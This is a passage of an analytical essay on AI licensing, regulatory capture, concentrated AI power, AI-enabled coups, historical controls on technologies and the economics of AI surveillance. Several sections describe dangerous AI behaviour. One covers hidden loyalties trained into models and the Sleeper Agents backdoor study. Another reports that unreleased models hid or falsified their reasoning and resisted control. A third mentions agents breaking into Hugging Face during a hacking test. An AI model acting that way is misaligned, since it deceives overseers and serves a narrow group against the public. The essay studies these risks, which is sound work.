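Two essays from 2023 argued that licensing would do that. OpenAI and others were then proposing licences for the most powerful models, and a group of researchers, many with links to OpenAI or Google, had published a white paper supporting safety standards for frontier AI.

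Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and let people use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. Staff at the company that built the model can still modify the full version and use it to build the next model faster than anyone outside, an advantage that grows as AI becomes more powerful.

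Other people who want power then have an overwhelming reason to obtain a full model. Some will steal one, and some will pay to train their own, which Howard estimated would cost around $100 million. Others will seek positions inside the licensed companies or on the licensing board, which Howard thought could become the most powerful group in the world. Seeking these positions is how a ruler would capture the licensing system, although Howard was mostly writing about companies.

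Howard argues that a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it, so he would instead regulate how people use AI. The white paper argued that developers must test models before release because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. An incident in July 2026 supports the white paper on this point. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Howard could reply that testing a model is a way of using it, but rules on use would then have to cover what developers do internally, which is close to regulating development.

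In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that a licensing requirement would be hard to enforce. Criminals would ignore it, so the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, a leading open language model of the time, could be trained for under $1 million. Licensing would work for a few years at most before too many people could afford to train such models. Meanwhile, it would leave a few companies in charge of the best models, with more influence over policy and over what people can say. A security flaw in one model could also affect thousands of products built on it.

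Licensing could fail to control AI and still concentrate power if it stops honest start-ups and universities but not thieves or foreign governments. The two effects can also occur at different times, because a licence that applies only to the frontier moves as the frontier does. Models from 2023 have become cheap to build, while the newest ones have become more expensive. The enforcement argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban on a fixed ability than against a licence for whatever is most capable at the moment, which is also the kind of rule that matters for exclusive access.

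### The disputes of September 2026

These arguments returned in September 2026, with much more at stake. Erickson's column outlines the events. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned, in a post that drew 165 million views, that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. He named METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as a suitable evaluator. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day.

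An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel and questioned METR's independence. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

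Four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. They allege harm to paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

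Antitrust specialists mostly opposed a special exemption too. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel about it, the most common answer was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but agency guidance would help. One panellist pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted direct regulation, arguing that the big developers had shown they would not act safely on their own.

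A joint slowdown would not by itself give the companies control over who builds AI. If four firms slow down and nobody stops the others, the others catch up, which is the usual problem for a cartel that cannot keep out new competitors. Critics therefore also have to explain how the others would be held back. Erickson argues that if Congress required federal approval for models above a certain size, Anthropic could meet the conditions but start-ups could not. Audits are a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product does. Erickson notes that Amodei's essay asked for audits and did not mention product liability. That is a fair reason for suspicion, though a company that sincerely feared disaster would also prefer audits before an accident to lawsuits after it.

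The US government did not take that second step. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball (2026) lists internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee among the commitments, but mentions no enforcement mechanism, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the document "morally binding". Elon Musk, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading only its own.

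Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports. A committee of each company's own board reads them. By contrast, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the pledge a positive step in many ways.

The pledge creates no legal barrier for new developers. It is at most corrosive capture, and even that is hard to show. Trump already opposed federal legislation on AI, so the companies may not have changed the outcome. Amodei had also asked Congress to make audits compulsory, and the day before the signing he brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, according to Görgen.

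The pledge could still lead to stricter rules, because it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, as Hürriyet Daily News reports. Görgen adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. If Congress made that body's standards a condition for building frontier AI, three incumbents would have written the entry requirements for everyone else. Trump has also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do. The first warning sign of capture by a ruler would be a committee with real power to refuse companies permission to build AI.

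### Concentration without capture

Few organizations build frontier AI, even though the United States does not require a license to do so. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says computing power on this scale is increasingly scarce. Universities that produced many of the original breakthroughs can no longer afford to take part. The R Street Institute also points to proprietary data and the cost of switching from one company's models to another's. All of these causes would remain without lobbying. Similarly, airline deregulation let in many new carriers, but after a long series of mergers four companies carried roughly 80% of US domestic passengers by the mid-2010s.

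One way to separate capture from these other causes is to estimate how many more firms would build frontier AI without a given rule. Suppose a licence costs $10 million in tests, audits and paperwork. That would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and probably deter nobody, but it would raise the cost of a $1 million model to $11 million. A licence that covers only the largest models adds little to the barriers that chips already create, while one that covers small models could drive out most developers.

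Official discretion over licences is a more serious danger than cost. If an official can refuse a developer who meets every published standard, the official can use the licence to exclude anyone, including a rival with billions of dollars. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, turned away companies that had the money to fly.

### How far control reaches now

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so how far these models lag behind proprietary ones is a rough measure of how much control the leading developers have today. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag in days, using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available proprietary model that had scored at least as well.

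On 3 December 2026 the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Erickson argues that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models will close unless the US government keeps it open, but Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, equivalent to proprietary models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more than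 most abilities to anyone trying to seize or resist power.

By these measures, nobody has close to exclusive access to capable AI. A company that failed to get a licence could download a model that would have been the world's best a few months earlier. A US licensing law could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing such a model, though it could forbid Americans to use it. If only American open-weight models remained legal, law-abiding users' lag behind the best models would roughly double, from three months to six. A ban on all open-weight models would leave those users with only what the licensed companies chose to offer. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

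But people who can run open-weight models still depend on others to build new ones. Only a small number of developers have enough chips to train these models and choose to give them away, and a law, a government order or a change in business strategy could make them stop. A lag of three months would also matter more if AI began to improve much faster. And Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use. The leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so their own staff could be considerably more than three months ahead of everyone else.

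## Whether control over a technology gives lasting control over a country

A company whose staff have much better AI than anyone else has a commercial advantage, but it is not obvious how that would let it rule a country. The Civil Aeronautics Board had great power over the airlines, yet nobody feared that it would overthrow Congress. People who warn about regulatory capture often skip the step from controlling a technology to controlling a country. They explain why a rule would leave only a few AI developers, then treat that as if it were already a dictatorship.

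*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the premise that even dictators depend on other people. A general planning a coup needs officers who will join in, other units that will stay in their barracks, and civil servants who will come to work the next morning. Any of these people can refuse or warn the government. AI that was more capable than humans could do their work instead, so a small group, or even one person, could attempt a coup that would once have needed many helpers.

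### How AI could make a coup easier

A head of state could openly build AI that obeys one person. A president might insist, for example, that the army's drones take orders directly from the presidential office, arguing that a longer chain of command would be too slow in a war. If such machines replaced enough soldiers and officials, the president could ignore an election result without anyone's agreement. This danger comes mostly from governments, since they have the armies, and people could at least notice it in advance.

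Hidden loyalties would be harder to see, because an AI system might pass every test and appear to obey the law while secretly serving whoever arranged its training. A chief executive whose company relied on AI for its research could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would build the same loyalty into its successors, without further human involvement, until one of them was running military equipment.

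Some experimental evidence supports the first part of this scenario. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the experiment did not test whether a model could stay loyal to a person in unfamiliar situations and pass that loyalty on to later models, which is much harder than reacting to a date.

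Licensing most directly affects exclusive access to AI, especially AI that outperforms human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties more dangerous, because someone with the best model could hide a loyalty from auditors who have only weaker models.

A captured licensing office would not create this situation by itself. If four companies hold licences and thousands of employees at each use its newest model, access is narrow but far from exclusive. One company would need a large lead over the others, and someone inside it would have to restrict the model to a small group.

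### From exclusive access to a seizure of power

Suppose that strict licences have left three companies building frontier AI, and that one of them moves far ahead when its models take over most of the research. Its chief executive lets only a dozen people use the newest model, citing the risk of theft, and few people object because the precaution is reasonable. The dozen ask the model to look for flaws in the software that controls the army's autonomous drones. It finds one, and they wait until the army has several thousand drones in service. They then take control of the drones, use them to surround the parliament and the main television stations, and warn all other army units to stay where they are.

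Davidson and his co-authors describe this kind of hacking as one path to a coup. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, gives it particular attention. The attackers would not have to defeat the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the other units did not intervene.

The plot depends on six conditions. The army must have bought autonomous weapons in large numbers and left them all open to the same flaw. Nobody else can have used AI to find the flaw first. The model must comply with the plotters' requests, and none of the dozen plotters can reveal the plot. They must then deal with millions of people who never voted for them, and with foreign governments, some of which have nuclear weapons. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the plot would succeed less than 2% of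 the time. But the conditions are not independent, because the plotters would use the same model to meet most of them. A model that can find the flaw can probably also plan the attack and draft the proclamation.

Rulers who took power in a coup using machines would have little to fear from insiders, the usual threat to a dictator, so Davidson and his co-authors expect their rule to be unusually stable. This stability is the main link between the capture route and lock-in.

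A lead of a few months in AI might be enough to seize power. To stay in power, the rulers would have to keep the lead indefinitely or use it to build something that no longer depended on it, such as an army that nobody at home could match. Foreign states with their own AI could remain a threat either way.

### What the companies are holding back

How close anyone is to exclusive access depends partly on models that outsiders never see. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some public events fit this account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for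 more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Under one proposal, the companies would keep their strongest AI internal and offer outsiders products built on it for business, science and mathematics. This would bring exclusive access much closer, even though the companies' motive was safety and nobody had captured a regulator or sought power.

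The report also gives reasons to doubt that this access could support a coup soon. Two rival companies have such models, so neither has a monopoly. More than two dozen people were willing to talk to a reporter, which suggests that a plot would be hard to keep secret. The sources also said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Someone planning a coup needs AI that obeys, and these companies can't be sure theirs does. Better methods of control would remove this obstacle, though, and the companies badly need such methods for other reasons.

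OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company told Mills that it would keep its best models private permanently.

### Could a leading company overpower a state?

A company that learned to control its models might be more frightening than one that could not. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading developer could become too powerful for any government to restrain.

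The argument begins with the need for AI to defend against threats from AI. Now that AI can find large numbers of security flaws, developers need AI to repair them fast enough. If AI makes fraud quicker and subtler, auditors may need AI to catch it. If intelligent drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, the police may need drones and AI surveillance of their own. Eventually every country's army depends on AI to defend against other armies.

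A country can live with this dependence while several companies offer AI of similar quality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But Cotra thinks a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose, to simplify, that a single number measures how capable a model is. A three-month lead makes the leader's model about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if that number doubles every six months, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

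In that situation no rival's AI could protect anyone from the leading company's AI. If Claude were in the lead, for instance, people might have to rely on Claude to defend them against Claude. The company could train its AI to obey the chief executive and then sell it to the army and the police. This would be much like the hidden loyalties described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Or the company could sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

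Cotra repeatedly says that the argument depends on how fast AI progress accelerates. If a chip shortage slows the leader down, or the acceleration is gradual, rivals stay close and the argument is much weaker. Building weapons would add further delay, because even a brilliant drone design poses no threat until a factory has made many drones. A company making them would need land, materials and a workforce of people or robots, and its neighbours would probably notice.

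A simple reply is that the government would see the threat and stop it. A frontier developer needs a great deal of electricity and data centres too big to hide. Police can arrest its executives, and officials can cut off a model's power without understanding the model. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks it much more likely that the state will partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch will have a lot of control over which models companies release and what goals those models have.

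The reply is convincing as long as the army has other suppliers and officials have their own sources of information. It is much weaker once the intelligence agencies use the company's AI to look for threats, and once shutting down the company's data centres would also shut down the country's defences. A government might also hesitate to stop a company that was keeping it ahead of a foreign rival. So the government would need a way to act without the company, and would have to use it early, while the danger was still easy to dispute.

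Cotra is interested in a rule that would make companies sell any model they use internally. Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI are now considering nearly the opposite. Both ideas are responses to the danger of very capable AI.

### A company that rules and a ruler who takes over a company

If Linch is right, the danger of lasting rule remains but the likely ruler changes. The East India Company, for example, took control of Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century and went on to govern much of India with its own army and tax collectors. But it owed its privileges to the British state. Parliament began to regulate its rule in 1773 and, after a huge rebellion, transferred its Indian territories in 1858 to the Crown, which was also unaccountable to Indians.

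The East India Company's soldiers were thousands of miles from London, but an American AI company has its offices and many of its computers in a country whose government has overwhelming military force. To seize power, the company would have to hide its intentions or move very quickly. Most citizens would also regard its rule as illegitimate from the first day.

A president can take over an AI company mostly in public. The president can plausibly cite national security, existing laws may allow the takeover, and no soldier has to change sides. The seizure of power comes later, when the president uses the AI against the opposition or refuses to leave office. The president already has a working state, including courts and a tax system, which a company would have to build or win over. But generals, judges and ambitious colleagues within that state might resist.

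The same licensing rule could lead to either outcome. If it leaves only three companies, each has fewer competitors to hold it back, and a president has only three companies to take over.

### Licensing the printing press

Governments have tried before to limit who could have powerful technologies. Five cases give some idea of how long such control lasts and whether it helps rulers stay in power.

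| Technology | Who held control | How they enforced it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in England | The crown and the Stationers' Company | Approval before printing, and searches | 1662–1679 and 1685–1695 under the Licensing Act | The Commons refused to renew the Act |
| Typewriters in Romania | The police | Registration of every machine | 1983–1989 | Revolution |
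| Copying machines in the Soviet Union | The KGB and the Communist Party | Signed permission and locked rooms | Early 1960s–1989 | The government gave up control |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | The shogunate, regional lords and villages | Registers, permits and harsh punishments | 1603–1867, with variations | The regime fell |
| Atomic bombs | The US government | Secrecy and ownership of materials | 1945–1949 | The Soviet Union built a bomb |

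English press licensing is the closest parallel to a captured AI licensing system, because the government and an industry ran it together. In 1557 the crown gave the Stationers' Company, a guild with 97 members, a near-monopoly on printing. UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act* describes the monopoly as a remedy against "seditious and heretical books". It protected the guild from competitors and gave it a commercial reason to help the crown hunt for illegal presses. The Licensing Act of 1662 continued this arrangement by statute.

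The allies did not trust each other. Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, doubted that the Stationers would police their own trade and resented their keeping any role in enforcement (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*). According to an essay from the publisher Gale, the government did not enforce the Act strictly.

Charles II had pressed for the 1662 Act because he partly blamed the liberty of the press for the rebellion against his father. He had some reason to, since in 1641 Parliament abolished the court that enforced Charles I's strict licensing decree of 1637, and civil war followed a year later. But later events give little sign that licensing kept kings on the throne. The Act lapsed in 1679, during a fierce campaign to exclude Charles II's brother James from the succession. Charles issued a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks in 1680,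 survived the crisis and remained king until his death. James II had the Act back in force from 1685 but lost the throne in 1688, when William of Orange invaded and many of James's officers changed sides.

The Act would expire unless Parliament renewed it, and in 1695 the Commons declined to do so. Deazley attributes this mainly to resentment of the Stationers' monopoly, which made books expensive and badly printed. The philosopher John Locke, who had called the Stationers "dull wretches", was a close friend of Edward Clarke, the MP who presented the Commons' reasons.

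Many historians regard the press freedom that followed as almost an accident. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, disagrees, noting that Locke also objected to licensing on principle. Locke thought that gagging people in case they spoke sedition made no more sense than imprisoning everyone who might commit treason. The two explanations are compatible, and the commercial one also applies to the end of airline regulation. In both cases, the privileges that led an industry to support controls eventually gave other people a reason to abolish them.

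After 1695 the government still punished writers, mainly under the law of seditious libel, according to the Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005). It had moved from controlling who could use the press to controlling what they did with it, which is roughly the change Howard wants for AI.

### Typewriters and copying machines

The communist governments of Romania and the Soviet Union tried to control machines that ordinary offices needed. A Romanian decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 made people register their typewriters with the police. Its stated purpose, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, was to stop troublemakers from typing anti-Communist leaflets. The police recorded and "fingerprinted" each machine, according to *Typewriters Declared "Deadly Weapons"* (1983), an article in The Eighth Hungarian Tribe, an émigré magazine hostile to the regime.

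The KGB had long kept samples of type from Soviet offices for the same reason. *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (Mikoyan, 2001) describes how the KGB traced an illegal political journal to a secretary's typewriter at a Moscow research institute. Only a few dozen copies existed, but five or six young people went to jail for a year.

Copying machines were harder to control. Mikoyan, who edited a magazine at another institute, needed signed permission from the director or a deputy to copy an article. Other people bribed the printing staff to copy philosophy and poetry, and when the director ordered a stop to it, the bribes got bigger. KGB agents tested offices by trying to use their copiers without permission, and often succeeded. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes six Xerox machines kept under similar rules in a back office of a Moscow publication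 in 1987. The reporter, who spent time there, describes getting round the rules several times by smiling sweetly.

Even when controls like these fail to keep people away from a machine, they can frighten them out of using it for politics. Mikoyan recalls no case in which the institute's printing staff copied anything politically dangerous. In Romania, underground publishing never became as widespread as in other communist countries. Radio Romania International attributes this to the severity of the political police, so it is hard to say how much the typewriter decree contributed.

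Ceaușescu fell less than seven years after the decree. City dwellers often spent three or four hours a day shopping for groceries, according to a first-hand account published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. They could tell that something was wrong without reading it in a leaflet. A speaker on Radio Romania International argued that tensions burst out violently because they had been kept hidden for more than a decade, whereas change in Czechoslovakia went smoothly. Silencing people may have protected Ceaușescu from criticism for a time, but it may also have left him with little warning.

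The Soviet Union's controls on copying equipment ended before the regime did. The Interior Ministry announced in 1989 that it would give them up, according to *For Your Eyes Only*, a blog post from the office-equipment company Cobb Technologies. By then Gorbachev had let newspapers print things that people used to copy in secret. The leadership abandoned the controls because it had changed its mind about openness, and a different leader might have kept them. Mikoyan says that the controls hindered researchers, and that the contradiction between educating people well and fearing their ideas contributed to the Soviet collapse.

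### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1867, seem to offer a much better precedent for lasting control. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese gave up firearms almost entirely for more than 200 years after 1637. If that were true, it would show that a government can take a powerful technology away from a whole society and stay in power for centuries.

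Japanese historians reject the claim, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain, one of the territories ruled by regional lords, had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so the number rose just when Perrin thought guns were disappearing. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200. In 1745, the 955 households in the villages of Shiiba mountain had 436 guns, which they used for hunting.

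The authorities did regulate guns, but they worried most about people using them on each other. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to annihilate any village that took up guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Regional lords kept the registers, while the villages did most of the daily work of controlling guns. One village refused to let a man keep using his gun because it thought he had selfish tendencies. The lords mostly avoided shooting at protesting villagers, partly because they feared losing their legitimacy, and the villagers rarely shot at the lords.

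Other accounts put more weight on restrictions. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, describes tight limits on making and owning weapons. The law may well have been stricter than the practice. Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, says that villages in some regions took over more control after the 1720s and that later surveys found many unregistered guns.

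The shogunate never had exclusive access to guns. It lasted more than two and a half centuries among well-armed villagers, so its long rule is poor evidence that rulers become safe by taking a technology away from everyone else. When it fell, its main opponents were large domains such as Satsuma and Chōshū. These had always had their own warriors and were by then buying modern rifles from abroad, so stricter control of hunting guns would not have stopped them.

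### The American atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb is the only one of the five technologies that gave its owner a weapon nobody else had. The US government tried hard to keep this monopoly. It worked with Britain to buy up uranium, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of fissile material in the country and barred it from sharing secrets even with the British. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the destruction of Hiroshima. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs saved the Soviets time, though they also had excellent physicists and a huge state programme.

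During those four years the United States often failed to get its way. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that summer Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, so the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. They also chose to use it less aggressively than they could have. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy, but President Truman did not make that threat.

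The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave Truman no power over voters at home. The Democrats lost both houses of Congress in 1946, and Truman won a close election in 1948. A government can't use an atomic bomb to run a ministry or find a dissident, and using one to break a strike would destroy the city. But the United States also had a functioning Congress and courts, so this case is weak evidence of what a dictator with a similar advantage would have done.

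### How AI differs

Like the banned texts, a trained AI model is easy to copy once stolen, because it is a file. But training a frontier model is more like building the bomb, because it requires scarce chips and enormous amounts of electricity, which a government can count and ration as it controls uranium. A government might therefore keep control over who builds such models much better than the Soviet Union kept control over photocopying, but a single leak could end its control over a finished model.

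The owner could also do far more with AI. A king who licensed printing presses kept them from his critics, but he could not use them to make arrests. Nuclear weapons could destroy a city but were no use for governing it. Someone with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to plan, persuade and spy, perhaps to fight, and to catch anyone who tried to build a rival system. The five cases are fairly good evidence about how hard it is to keep a tool from other people, but much weaker evidence about what a ruler could do with one this versatile.

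Old controls often failed because of the people who ran them. Stationers looked after their own business, printing staff took bribes, and clerks let a friendly reporter use the copier. Bribes would not work on an AI system that checked every request, although someone might trick it. Controlling AI might also hold a country back less. The Soviet Union slowed its own researchers by restricting copiers, but a ruler who kept control of the best AI and let companies sell products based on it could still get much of the economic benefit.

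Four years is much longer than any lead that AI companies are known to have today. But if progress accelerates as Cotra fears, a four-month lead in AI could give a bigger advantage than America's four-year lead in atomic weapons did. There is little historical evidence on this point, because earlier technologies such as the printing press and the atomic bomb could not design better versions of themselves.

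## How AI surveillance and automated enforcement work

A state doesn't need the best AI to follow the surveillance route. It already has police, prisons and tax records, but it has usually lacked enough staff to watch everyone. In East Germany, the Stasi tried to solve this by recruiting. By the late 1980s it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, so the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one person for every 57 if informers are included. At one for every 57, China would need about 25 million people and the United States about six million.

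These people collected information, linked it to individuals, ranked them by how threatening they seemed, decided what to do about them, and carried out those decisions. AI has taken over much more of the early steps than the later ones.

### Collecting information

Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked in secret rooms at East Germany's 15 letter-sorting offices, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents. They picked out letters by address or appearance and paid particular attention to foreign mail. Couriers took the letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them and resealed them, usually within twelve hours. In October 1989 the Stasi had 2,192 officers doing this work.

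Telephone calls were harder to monitor. By the late 1980s the Stasi could tap up to 4,000 domestic calls at once, but it had far too few people to analyse them, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*. If all 4,000 lines were in constant use, they would produce 96,000 hours of talk a day, and listening to it all would take 12,000 people working eight hours each. The department responsible had just over 1,000 employees, some of whom worked on the equipment.

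People carry phones, pay by card and drive past cameras, so most records of what they do are digital from the start. AI makes audio and images searchable by transcribing speech, matching faces to names, and logging journeys from number plates. Flock Safety, an American company, has plate-reading cameras in more than 6,000 US cities, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that Clearview AI, a face-search company that US police use, has collected over 60 billion images.

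Surveillance still misses conversations that nobody records and messages that only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt. To read those messages, a state has to break into a phone or get somebody into the conversation, as the Stasi did with informers. AI might act as an informer too. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that spend months building up a posting history and then join protesters' private chat groups.

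### Linking records to people

The police can learn little from a letter until they know who wrote it and who else that person writes to. Stasi officers noted the connections between senders and recipients on cards filed by name. They filled in the gaps from the police register of residents, and each new link took someone a few minutes.

Software now does this matching in bulk. Ball explains that people may tie an anonymous account to their real name, and perhaps their home address, by connecting TikTok to a shop for a discount or logging in to a delivery service through X just once. Anyone who buys the right datasets can then find that link and use it to identify the person's contacts.

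Errors in one database can spread through every system linked to it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that many US law enforcement databases are out of date or contain errors. If the police never remove a recovered car from a list of stolen ones, every camera that checks the list will report the car as stolen, even when its owner is driving it.

### Ranking people by risk

An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one reader could read about 800 letters a day, which would leave 36 seconds for each letter in an eight-hour day. The Bundesarchiv doubts that this was a regular workload, because the letters varied in length and handwriting and the list of things to look for kept growing.

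Analysis was still the bottleneck when states could collect almost anything. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks, recalls that the US National Security Agency struggled to show Congress what its mass data collection had achieved. After spending billions of dollars, it could point to one donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. The agency had gathered far more than it could analyse. Language models can read all of this data, follow slang and sarcasm reasonably well, and summarise what they find. According to Rozenshtein, the FBI already uses algorithms to judge the urgency and credibility of thousands of calls to its tip line each day.

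A model cannot rank threats well if nobody can say what a threat looks like. The police platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, records donations to mosques, and even facial expressions and skin pores can count against someone. Its cameras use advanced computer vision, but investigators who examined the platform found that simple rules determined whom to detain. The rules were accurate enough for a government willing to detain huge numbers of people, including many who threatened nobody.

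### Deciding and acting

Most governments say that a person makes the final decision. East Germany had prosecutors and judges too, but the Stasi could in practice veto the appointment of those who handled its cases, which gave them good reason to agree with the Stasi.

Lack of time can have a similar effect. Israel's army used an AI system called Lavender to recommend people in Gaza as targets. The army says that analysts checked each recommendation against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports say analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, just long enough to confirm that the target was male, although the system made errors in about 10% of cases. Officials in Amsterdam had time to examine a model for detecting welfare fraud. The developers found in testing that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city abandoned it after several audits. The city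 could also do this more easily than an army could abandon a targeting system during a war.

Enforcement is easy to automate when the action is electronic. A computer can freeze a bank account, cancel a train ticket or block a connection, and US government systems block more than a billion suspicious network connections a year. Arrests still require officers, even when software finds the people to be detained. In 2022 the Moscow police detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after finding them through Sfera, the face-recognition system that lets passengers pay for the metro.

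### The cost of reading everyone's messages

A rough calculation shows how much cheaper it has become to read mail. If all 2,192 mail officers did nothing but read, and each actually got through 800 letters a day, they would read about 438 million letters in a year of 250 working days. Assume that an officer would cost $50,000 a year today, that a cheap language model costs $1 per million tokens (the word fragments it processes), and that each letter takes 1,000 tokens, including the model's instructions and a short verdict.

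| Assumption | Officers | Language model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 letters per officer per day | $110 million | $440,000 | 250 to 1 |
| 100 letters per officer per day | $110 million | $55,000 | 2,000 to 1 |
| 800 letters, with a model ten times dearer | $110 million | $4.4 million | 25 to 1 |

People also write far more than they did in 1989. If 16 million people each sent 50 short messages a day, at 30 tokens a message, the same cheap model could read them all for about $9 million a year, or 55 cents per person.

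Automated reading saves labor only in monitoring communications. The Stasi's departments for mail, domestic calls, and foreign calls and radio had about 6,100 employees, or 7% of its full-time staff. The rest did work such as running informers, questioning suspects and breaking into flats. Automated reading could even create more of this work. If the model flagged one message in 100,000, the police would have 8,000 new leads every day, and if each took an officer half a day to check, they would need 4,000 officers. A state could reduce that number by automating the checks as well, or by not caring much whether the leads were right.

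### Surveillance in China

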